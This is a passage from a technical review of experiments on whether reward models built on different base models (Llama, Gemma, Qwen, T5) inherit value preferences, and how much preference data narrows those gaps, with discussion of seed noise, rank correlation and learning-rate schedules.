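Using identical settings can also bias the comparison. A learning rate that suits one base model may be too low for another, and the reward model trained from the second would then keep more of its initial bias only because it had learned less. Repeating the experiment with the best learning rate for each base model would check for this.

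Base models from different companies also differ in corpus, architecture, size and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a study of chat models. They fine-tuned one Llama model eleven times on survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, varying the share of answers from one party's side between runs, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then put the resulting checkpoints, which had the same architecture and tokenizer but very different opinions, through the same further training. Using this design with reward models would show how well preference data erase a preference of known size. It would be weaker evidence about preferences from pretraining, which may be harder to remove than those just added by a short fine-tuning run.

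### How much two seeds differ

Two runs that start from the same base model and train on the same preference pairs produce different reward models if their seeds differ. A difference between reward models trained from different base models is therefore evidence that the base model matters only if it is larger than the usual difference between seeds.

Noise between seeds can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, using LoRA at rank 32, and ran one configuration with three different seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and about twice the 3.4-point margin that comes from having only 1,000 questions. But the seed had no visible effect on the share of Greek in the model's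 reasoning, which was about 100% in all three runs. The noise must therefore be measured on the same quantity as the gap. Stable accuracy between seeds is little evidence that the ranking of "love" and "freedom" is stable.

They also give a standard formula for the number of seeds a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

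$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds for each base model, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their $s$ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires 11 seeds and one of 3.2 points requires 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, especially when one of them is so far from the other two.

Reward models vary between runs too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained separately on the same data and the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Across four categories of RewardBench, the ten scores for the same response had a variance between 3 and 14. This probably overstates the disagreement that matters, because it includes variation in the arbitrary constant $C(x)$. Researchers should measure the noise in reward differences or ranks instead.

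Christian and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds, so their experiment gives no direct estimate of the noise in each gap.

The choice of test responses adds further uncertainty. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for uncertainty from both the seeds and the test items. It randomly samples each with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed results shows how much the original result depends on the particular seeds and items. For a base-model gap, the researcher would resample the seeds of each base model separately but use the same resampled words for both, because both reward models score the same words.

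Varying the fine-tuning seed can't show whether a gap comes from how Google or Meta generally trains its models or from chance events in one pretraining run. To separate these causes, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 versions of the language model BERT with different pretraining seeds. Even with several pretraining runs, one bad run can distort the comparison. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of nine language models that differed only in pretraining seed ended up far from the rest after their loss jumped suddenly during training. The origin of the gap makes no practical difference, though, to a developer choosing between two released base models.

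### Accuracy and rank correlation

Held-out accuracy, the share of new preference pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher, is the usual measure of a reward model but a poor measure of convergence. Two reward models that are each right on 70% of pairs may be wrong on entirely different pairs, and so disagree on 60% of all pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the accuracy of 25 reward models for summaries had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, yet models from different pretraining seeds chose a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. Wen, Lou and colleagues found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that reward models with similar accuracy can also lead to different chat models.

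Raw scores are no better, since they differ between reward models in scale as well as by an arbitrary constant. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives an average occupational bias of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another. Most of that difference comes from the scale of the models' scores rather than from how biased they are.

Ranks avoid both problems. A common measure is Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of items and counts how often two reward models put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, with no ties, then

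$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{share in the same order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A $\tau$ of 0.75 means that the two models put 87.5% of pairs in the same order. Spearman's correlation, which Eisenstein and colleagues used, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the reward differences. If one reward model's differences are ten times another's, $\tau$ is still 1, but reinforcement learning with the same settings would push a chat model much harder with the first. A correlation over many items can also hide a disagreement about a few. Suppose two reward models rank 85,000 tokens, of which 82 are words for the values under study. Those 82 words form 3,321 of the roughly 3.6 billion pairs. If the models ordered all 3,321 pairs oppositely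 and every other pair alike, $\tau$ would still round to 1.00000. Because a high overall $\tau$ is compatible with a large base-model gap on a particular value, researchers need to measure that gap directly.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each of ten published reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in reward models built on Gemma and about 128,000 in those built on Llama 3. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking of one-token answers without sampling from a chat model. Most preference data contain full-length responses, so one-token answers are well outside the training distribution.

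Measuring values from the ranking requires a list of words for each value. Christian and colleagues used the Big Two dictionary, which psychologists compiled to detect agency (individual goals such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships such as love and family) in text. Many of its entries are word stems. The stem "achiev" covers "achieve" and "achievement", but "win" would also match "winter", so the team wrote out 963 plausible words by hand, 162 of them nouns. For each reward model, they then calculated the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. The base-model gap is the difference between two reward models in either median, or in the distance between the medians.

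Different tokenizers complicate the comparison. A token ranked 5,000th is in the top 2% of a Gemma vocabulary but only in the top 4% of a Llama 3 vocabulary, and one tokenizer may split a word that another keeps whole. Researchers usually rank only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, about 85,000 for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. This leaves out many longer words. Only 82 of the Big Two nouns, in lower case, are single tokens in both vocabularies. But a reward model can score any text, so instead of searching exhaustively, researchers can have both models score the same list of whole words. Christian and colleagues did this with their nouns, including those that span several tokens.

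Word frequency also affects the results. In the 2025 study, most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. A list of common words can therefore outrank a list of rare ones for reasons unrelated to values. Comparing two reward models on the same list removes most of this effect, unless word frequency affects one model's scores more than the other's. Negative prompts are a useful check, because a reward model that values relationships should rank words about them high among the greatest things and low among the worst. Christian and colleagues' later study used 27 positive and 27 negative prompts.

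The larger limit is that people don't use chat assistants mainly for one-word answers. The 2025 paper calls the ecological validity of its findings uncertain, meaning they may not carry over to how developers use reward models. The paper also reports similar patterns from a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but such a search can't cover every possible answer. A gap in the ranks of single words is best treated as a sensitive test for inherited preferences, not as a measure of how much they affect ordinary responses.

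### Settling is not the same as converging

Comparing each checkpoint with the last one from the same run shows when a reward model stops changing, but not where it ends up. Christian and colleagues made this comparison using Kendall's $\tau$ over token ranks. It rose steadily in every run, and by step 4,000 of 9,578 it had reached about 0.75 for the Llama reward model and about 0.85 for the Gemma one. But $\tau$ must reach 1 at the end of any run, because the last checkpoint is compared with itself, and the checkpoints just before it are bound to be similar.

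Suppose that two reward models are trained from different base models. One ranks family words 400 places above success words early in training and 250 places above them at the end, while the other goes from 50 places to 100. Each model steadily approaches its own final ranking, but the gap between the two shrinks only from 350 places to 150. To test for convergence, researchers should compute $\tau$ and the gap in value ranks between the two reward models at each checkpoint. They also need the same figures for two reward models trained from a single base model with different seeds. The effect of the base model on a given measure has disappeared when reward models from different base models differ no more than reward models from different seeds.

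Models can grow less alike while each improves, so falling loss does not show that they are converging. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models of 14 to 410 million parameters that differed only in pretraining seed. They measured how far apart the models' predictions were at checkpoints spaced roughly by doubling. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models became much more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 while they learned to use context. After that, the larger models slowly came back together, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Prediction error fell throughout, including while the models moved apart.

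A fine-tuning run starts from a model that already uses context, so it may not have to go through these phases. The study still shows why two checkpoints are too few, because a researcher who looked only at steps 256 and 2,000 would have concluded that the models were diverging permanently.

### Plateaus from a falling learning rate

A gap can also stop shrinking because training has almost stopped. Developers often lower the learning rate over a run, commonly along a cosine curve that falls slowly at first, then faster, and flattens near the end. If the rate follows this curve to zero, 82% of the run's total learning rate (the sum over all steps) comes in the first half and only 2.5% in the last quarter.

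Suppose a gap of 100 shrinks at a rate proportional to its size and to the learning rate, and nothing else keeps it from closing. If a run with a cosine learning rate schedule reduces the gap to 50, the gap is about 57 halfway through the run and 51 after three quarters, so on a graph it appears to level off at 50. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak for the same number of steps, the gap would have fallen to 25 and would still be shrinking.

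*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes the same problem in pretraining. The loss drops toward the end of a cosine run because the learning rate is falling, so extending the loss curve past the planned end gives a false forecast. The final learning rate is also usually too low for much further progress. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that, because the learning rate affects the loss in this way, a checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run is not equivalent to one from a run planned for a different length.

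The 2024 paper keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. In its experiments, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the results of a well-tuned cosine schedule. To compare reward models at several points in training with fairly little extra compute, researchers could keep one main run at a constant rate and start a short cooldown from each checkpoint they want to measure. All the measured checkpoints would then have finished with the same kind of cooldown. Separate runs of different lengths also work if each completes its own schedule and researchers compare only the final checkpoints.

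Christian and colleagues report their learning rate but not whether it fell during training. In their main comparison, the ranks levelled off about a third of the way through training. With a cosine schedule, 39% of the learning rate summed over all training steps would still have remained at that point. A falling learning rate alone probably doesn't explain a plateau that early.

### Telling a floor from a slow decline

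Even with clean measurements, a few dataset sizes may not reveal where a gap is heading. Consider two invented gaps, measured in ranks, that both start at 100 with 13,000 pairs. One has a floor of 30, and the rest of it falls with the square root of the number of pairs $n$:

$$g_1(n) = 30 + 70\left(\frac{13{,}000}{n}\right)^{0.5}$$

The other has no floor but declines more slowly:

$$g_2(n) = 100\left(\frac{13{,}000}{n}\right)^{0.29}$$

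| Preference pairs | Gap with a floor of 30 | Gap declining to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 27,000 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| 53,000 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| 106,000 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| 850,000 | 38.7 | 29.8 |
| 10 million | 32.5 | 14.6 |

Christian and colleagues used the first four sizes with their larger dataset, Unified Feedback. Over that range, the two gaps differ by at most 2.3 ranks, which is too little to tell them apart with one run per size and seed noise of several ranks. At 10 million pairs, one gap is more than twice the other.

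More seeds would help, but a wider range of dataset sizes would help more. Suppose the first curve is the true one and each reward model's rank varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5. The researchers don't know the curve in advance, so they find the best-fitting decline to zero and test whether the data rule it out. To have a 90% chance of ruling it out at the 5% significance level, they would need about 120 seeds per base model at each of the four sizes. If they keep doubling the data until they have seven sizes, the largest being 850,000 pairs, they need only about 9 seeds per base model at each size. The wider experiment also takes less training in total, about 15 million pairs per epoch for each base model compared with 24 million.

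These figures assume that the gap follows a single smooth curve of this kind. A real gap that combines common and rare features can level off before falling again. A test should therefore cover at least a 65-fold range of distinct pairs, from 13,000 to 850,000, and measure the gap at each size to within about two ranks on this scale. Unified Feedback contains about 850,000 pairs, so researchers could run such a test with existing data. They would need still more data or greater precision to distinguish a floor of 10 from a floor of zero.

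## The experiment that tracked inherited values through reward model training

Christian and colleagues have run the most direct test so far of whether preference data removes an inherited value. They measured a difference in values between public reward models, found the same difference in the base models, and then trained their own reward models to see how the difference changed during training. The results are open to interpretation because they trained only one reward model for each combination of base model and dataset, and their datasets span too narrow a range for a firm test of convergence.

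### Ten public reward models

The work began with a difference between two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

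To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues took ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. Their 54 prompts combined three positive and three negative adjectives with three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. Each reward model scored a list of agency and communion nouns as answers.

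Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words such as "friends" and "relationships" lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the models differ in their values. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random value from the higher group is above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

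The top of the ranking matters most in practice, because best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning both favour the highest-scoring answers. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based reward models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based ones. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in the top ten, so they favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models.

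Results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, were less consistent. With positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed with negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Those differences may reflect something other than values, such as how common the words are in each model's training text.

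A survey of public models can't isolate the effect of the base model. The ten models came from five developers with different methods. They also differed in size, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The same difference in the base models

Christian and colleagues then gave the same prompts to the language models and ranked 82 of the nouns by log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model answers with that word. Among the instruction-tuned versions, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and communion words lower. Negative prompts again reversed the pattern. The purely pretrained versions differed in the same way and almost as strongly (the F statistic for the interaction was 43.2, against 58.3 for the instruction-tuned versions), so instruction tuning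 did not create the difference.

A reward model inherits the features that produce these probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. The two base models assign these words different log-probabilities, but that doesn't explain why a new scoring layer would favor the same words as its base model. One plausible reason is that judges tend to prefer responses that are also likely under a good language model, so training could teach the scoring layer to reward whatever is likely under its own base model. The study doesn't test this, and its authors leave the question of how reward models inherit values to interpretability research.

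They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, given earlier, combines a starting model and a reward into a new model. Solving it for the reward gives the one that would turn model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Ranking every token by this log-ratio should reveal what $\pi_2$ favours compared with $\pi_1$. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever produce take the extreme positions, because tiny probabilities can differ by enormous factors. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

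$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second.

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with probability 0.5. The log-ratio is 1.61 and the average probability is 0.3, so the MWLR, their product, is 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-8}$ has a log-ratio of 9.2. Ranking by log-ratio alone would put it far above "Freedom", but its MWLR is about 0.00000005.

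To check that the MWLR detects real changes in values, the team fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original model on nine prompts held out from the fine-tuning. All ten words ranked in the MWLR's top ten when the test prompts had the same chat format as the training prompts. A version weighted only by the second model's probability did equally well, but the team preferred the MWLR because swapping the two models reverses the MWLR's ranking.

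With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second to last at −0.39, above only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. This is striking because the method doesn't single out words about values. But the list isn't purely about agency. "Friend" ranked sixth among the tokens that Llama favoured, and several others near the top, such as "Un" and "Cur", are probably the beginnings of longer words.

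The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The 21 results are not independent, because they come from only ten models and the models in each family share much of their development.

The gap between the two words grew with model size, with one exception. When Gemma models were compared with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored 0.50 for the smallest Gemma, 0.83 for the 9-billion-parameter one and 1.29 for the largest. Since the Llama model stayed the same, the increase means that larger Gemma models gave "Freedom" less probability. However, the MWLR depends on absolute probabilities, so it tends to grow when a model becomes more certain of its most likely answer. Reward models do not use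 that certainty, so the trend does not establish that reward models built on larger base models have larger gaps.

### Training matched pairs of reward models

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues built reward models on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both using the two-epoch LoRA method described earlier, with identical settings that included the AdamW optimiser and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens. The preference pairs came either from Skywork v0.2, which contains about 77,000 pairs, or from subsets of Unified Feedback, a larger collection that does not overlap with Skywork.

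| Preference data | Pairs | Steps in one epoch | Steps in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 13,000 | about 800 | about 1,600 |
| Unified Feedback | 27,000 | about 1,700 | about 3,400 |
| Unified Feedback | 53,000 | about 3,300 | about 6,600 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 4,789 | 9,578 |
| Unified Feedback | 106,000 | about 6,600 | about 13,300 |

At each checkpoint of the Skywork runs, they scored every token as an answer to the single prompt about the greatest thing ever. As in the public models, the Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma one did, and the Gemma one ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. After that, the ranks of both kinds of words stayed roughly constant until the end of training.

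Between steps 1,000 and 9,578, individual words moved as they would if the two reward models were becoming more alike. The Gemma reward model raised the agency word "choice" and lowered "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama reward model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The team picked the words that had moved most, so these examples illustrate the shift but don't measure its size.

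Reward models trained on more pairs showed a smaller gap between Llama and Gemma at the end of training. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. The source of the data seemed to matter little.

The 100,000 figure is rough. It rests mainly on the 106,000-pair runs, with one reward model per base model, and the next smaller Unified Feedback subset has only half as many pairs. One unusual run could therefore shift the apparent threshold considerably. Mitigating the gap also doesn't necessarily mean removing it.

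### Qwen and the regularised models

In an appendix, the team added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Qwen reward model preferred communion to agency even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between communion and agency did not narrow during training on Skywork and, if anything, appeared to widen. The Qwen and Llama reward models also still differed at the largest quantity of data. Christian and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory and acknowledge that more data might still close the gap.

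The Qwen result makes the Llama and Gemma results harder to explain as a simple pull toward what the data support. Llama started on the agency side and Gemma on the communion side, and each moved toward the other side. If the preference pairs determined a position somewhere in between, Qwen should also have moved toward agency, since it started further toward communion than Gemma. It did not, even though it trained on the same pairs with the same settings.

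The shared learning rate may have suited Qwen poorly, or Qwen's features may have represented the relevant contrast too weakly for training to pick it up. The training pairs may also contain so little about agency and communion that each model's ranking of these words shifted mainly as a side effect of learning other things. In that case, Llama's and Gemma's rankings could have moved closer together partly by chance. Christian and colleagues did not run experiments that would distinguish these explanations, such as searching for the best learning rate for each base model.

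Qwen is an example of settling without converging. At step 4,000, its token ranking was as close to its final ranking as Gemma's was (Kendall's $\tau$ was about 0.85 for both), but Qwen's value gap had not narrowed.

Public models trained on much more data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues introduced a regulariser that keeps the inherited features useful for generating text while the scoring layer learns. They trained their released models, called GRMs, with this regulariser on about 632,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets, then used ordinary Bradley–Terry training on Skywork. Christian and colleagues found a "striking" agency/communion gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based GRMs.

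These models should have had the smallest gap if only the quantity of data mattered. But the regulariser is meant to preserve what the base model contributed, and Christian and colleagues point out that it may have preserved the value difference too. These models were also trained on a different mixture of data. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train on the same 632,000 pairs without the regulariser. Yang and colleagues trained on subsets of Unified Feedback with 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, also for two epochs with LoRA, so runs of nearly this size are practical.

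### What the plateau can and cannot establish

The flat part of the Skywork curves is the main evidence that training leaves part of an inherited preference in place. The ranks levelled off near step 3,200, about a third of the way through training, after about 51,000 pairs. One epoch lasted 4,789 steps, so no pair had yet appeared twice, and memorising repeated pairs can't explain why the gap stopped narrowing when it did.

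After that point, however, most of the training repeated the same pairs. Of the roughly 6,400 remaining steps, only about 1,600 used new pairs (about 25,500 of them), and the other 4,800 were a second pass through the whole dataset. The plateau is therefore good evidence that repeating the same pairs did not close the gap, but much weaker evidence about the effect of new ones.

The curves also leave out the start of training. By the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, each reward model had trained on 16,000 pairs, more than the smallest Unified Feedback subset contains. Training removes an inherited preference fastest where the pairs provide plenty of evidence, so the part that was easiest to remove may have disappeared before the first measurement. The full inherited difference could have been much larger than the widest gap on the graph, in which case the share that survived was correspondingly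 smaller.

The unreported learning rate schedule could also have flattened the curves. Suppose that the gap shrinks in proportion to its size and to the learning rate, with no floor, and that it halved between steps 1,000 and 4,000. By step 9,578, it would shrink by another 72% at a constant learning rate, 40% if the rate fell linearly to zero, and 31% with a cosine schedule. A schedule could therefore explain some of the flattening, but not a completely level gap. The team has released its training code and checkpoints, and repeating the Skywork runs at a constant rate would test this.

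It is harder to tell whether the gap was really level, because the curves come from one prompt and one run for each base model. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models' scores are sensitive to how a prompt is framed, so another wording might have given a somewhat different curve. This kind of noise could easily hide a slow decline.

### How both findings can be true

The two main results seem to conflict. Within the Skywork runs, more training stopped narrowing the gap after about 51,000 pairs, yet across the Unified Feedback runs the gap was smaller at 106,000 pairs than at 53,000. The simplest explanation for both is that the gap shrinks slowly and steadily, but only when the model trains on new pairs.

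Suppose the gap is proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of distinct pairs, and a second epoch doesn't reduce it further. The gap would fall by only about 11% from 51,000 to 77,000 pairs, then stay level for the second half of the run. With one prompt and one seed, that would look like a plateau from the first third onward. From 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap would fall by 47%, which is easy to see. The exponent is invented, but any similarly slow decline would produce both patterns.

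Another possibility is that the inherited preference plateaus at a different level for each dataset, depending on which comparisons the dataset contains. If a comparison that would correct the preference appears on average once in 20,000 pairs, a random set of 13,000 pairs has a 52% chance of containing none. For a set of 106,000, the chance is about 0.5%. Training on the smaller set could then continue indefinitely without correcting the preference, while training on a larger set would bring it to a lower plateau.

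Runs with more pairs also had more training steps, so the longer training may itself have helped. The plateau comes from Skywork and the decline with quantity comes mostly from Unified Feedback, so the two datasets may differ in how often they set one value against another. Only one of the final gaps comes from Skywork, which gives little basis for ruling this out.

The checkpoints from the 106,000-pair runs could narrow down these explanations. If only new pairs reduce the gap, it should keep falling until the first epoch ends, at about step 6,600, and then level off. If the gap levels off near step 3,200, at a lower value than in the Skywork runs, that would suggest that the content of the data determines the plateau. If the gap keeps falling through the second epoch, the number of steps matters too, at least for that dataset.

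Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates value biases that preference modelling can't readily overcome. That conclusion fits Qwen well, but for Llama and Gemma their results support only the narrower claim that datasets of fewer than about 100,000 pairs left a visible difference between reward models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

### One-word answers and small models

The team anticipated the objection that the results might depend on the choice of prompt, and replies that the difference between Llama and Gemma held across all 54 versions. This is convincing for the ten public reward models and for the base models, but the training curves still rely on a single prompt. Scoring the saved checkpoints with the other 53 would take little compute and would show whether the gap levels off at the same point for each prompt.

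To defend the use of one-word answers, they cite the 2025 study's search for longer answers. The tokens the trained reward models scored highest give some reason for caution, though. At the end of training on Skywork, the Llama reward model's top five tokens included "groot" and ".SUCCESS" as well as "LOVE". The Qwen reward model's top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently part of the word "merchantability", which appears in software licences. Scores for isolated tokens clearly reflect much that has nothing to do with values. Taking the median over many agency and communion words reduces the influence of odd scores for individual tokens.

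Christian and colleagues note that the public reward models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters and that the difference in log-probabilities extends to models of 70 billion. The preference is therefore not limited to small models. No run in the study tests whether preference data removes it at the same rate in large ones. A larger model might learn the relevant contrast from fewer pairs, or it might start with a larger gap. The team lists scaling laws for model size and data quantity among the work still to do.

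The study also measured only two value dimensions during training. The paper warns that removing differences between base models across many values at once may take more data than narrowing this one. It cites a concurrent study of chat models by Murthy and colleagues, which also found that gaps between base models narrowed during training but did not close.

### Work since the study

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the training experiment. The closest later study, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), tested five public reward models for several known biases. Three of them, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, were trained with the same Skywork-V2 pipeline, so differences among them are easier to attribute to the base model than differences between unrelated public models.

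To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics questions with three answers each: a concise correct one, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy. All five models showed a bias, but not in the same direction. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove a preference for length. Length is therefore a poor guide to what reward models inherit, since training data can apparently reverse the bias.

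Every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer contained such an expression, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Because this bias appears with every base model, it more likely comes from something the models share, such as the habits of human judges, than from any one model's pretraining. Fein and colleagues did not measure agency and communion or vary the amount of preference data, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that the Llama–Gemma gap shrinks.

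In a companion paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting a reward model on one measure can shift the problem to another, so a gap that does shrink may not mean the problem is gone. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on long responses, using four seeds per setting. The responses became shorter, but the chat model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately, neither of which happened without the penalty.

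Lamparth and colleagues studied deliberate corrections to the reward, not the gradual effect of more preference pairs, so the parallel with inherited values is loose. Still, a developer who added comparisons about freedom and love until the gap between Llama and Gemma closed could not be sure that differences on loyalty or authority had also closed. Researchers could also use the released checkpoints to measure those differences.

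## Reward models trained on the same data from different starting points

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in corpus, architecture, size and later training, so the value gaps that Christian and colleagues found can't be traced to any one of these differences. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2023 by changing only the pretraining seed of T5, an older family of Google language models. They measured scores and accuracy, not values, but their experiment is probably the clearest evidence that the starting point alone can change a reward model.

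### Twenty-five reward models that differ only in their seeds

The team pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size had the same architecture, corpus and training objective but different pretraining seeds. The seed set a model's starting weights and determined which part of the corpus it trained on, since no run was long enough to cover it all. The team then fine-tuned each model five times with different fine-tuning seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks, rating summaries of Reddit posts and rating replies from a chat assistant, used preference pairs. The third, rating the factual accuracy of news summaries, used labels on single examples.

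This design rules out differences between corpora or architectures as the cause of a disagreement between two reward models. The repeated fine-tuning runs also show how much disagreement comes from fine-tuning alone, which Christian and colleagues did not measure.

On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on assistant replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. They agreed much less when each picked the best of 16 new answers from a chat model. Two reward models choosing at random would pick the same answer 6% of the time.

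| Task and reward model size | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, shared pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 40% | 57% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 41% | 62% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 41% | 58% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 44% | 55% |

The two columns differ at every model size, which means the pretraining seed still affects the trained reward models. The advantage of a shared pretraining seed is smaller in the larger models, falling from 25 points to 17 on summaries and from 21 to 11 on replies. But this is mostly because reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed less, not because those with different pretraining seeds agreed more.

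Picking the best of 16 is a demanding test of agreement, because a tiny change in score can swap two answers of nearly equal quality. The 3-billion-parameter models ranked just two summaries in the same order 78% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed and 86% if they shared one (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.56 and 0.72).

Some of the disagreements were over summaries whose scores were not close. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher on average than a random summary. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed scored the choice 1.96 higher, and those with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 higher. About 11% of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when only the fine-tuning seed changed, and 24% when the pretraining seed changed too. For the smallest models, the reductions were 6% and 20%.

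Eisenstein and colleagues call this pattern underspecification. The five pretraining runs probably produced somewhat different internal features, and each reward model relied on its own features when generalising to unfamiliar answers.

Some disagreement remains even when the features are identical. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained ten scoring layers on one frozen Gemma model and also compared the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. This difference varied substantially across the ten layers, even though the arbitrary constant in the reward cannot affect it. Each layer had only 2,048 weights, and a dataset with many more pairs than that would normally cover every direction at least weakly. The disagreement therefore probably came from directions in which training had made little progress, and longer training might have reduced it.

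### Why optimising a chat model widens the disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues next used the reward models to train a summariser by reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries of each test post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original summariser was weak. It was also lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds than for those with the same seed.

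The reward models did not change during this training, but the summaries did. Suppose that each reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error of its own, with the errors independent of each other and of the quality. If quality has variance $v_q$ across the answers and each model's error has variance $v_e$, the correlation between the two models' scores is

$$\frac{v_q}{v_q + v_e}$$

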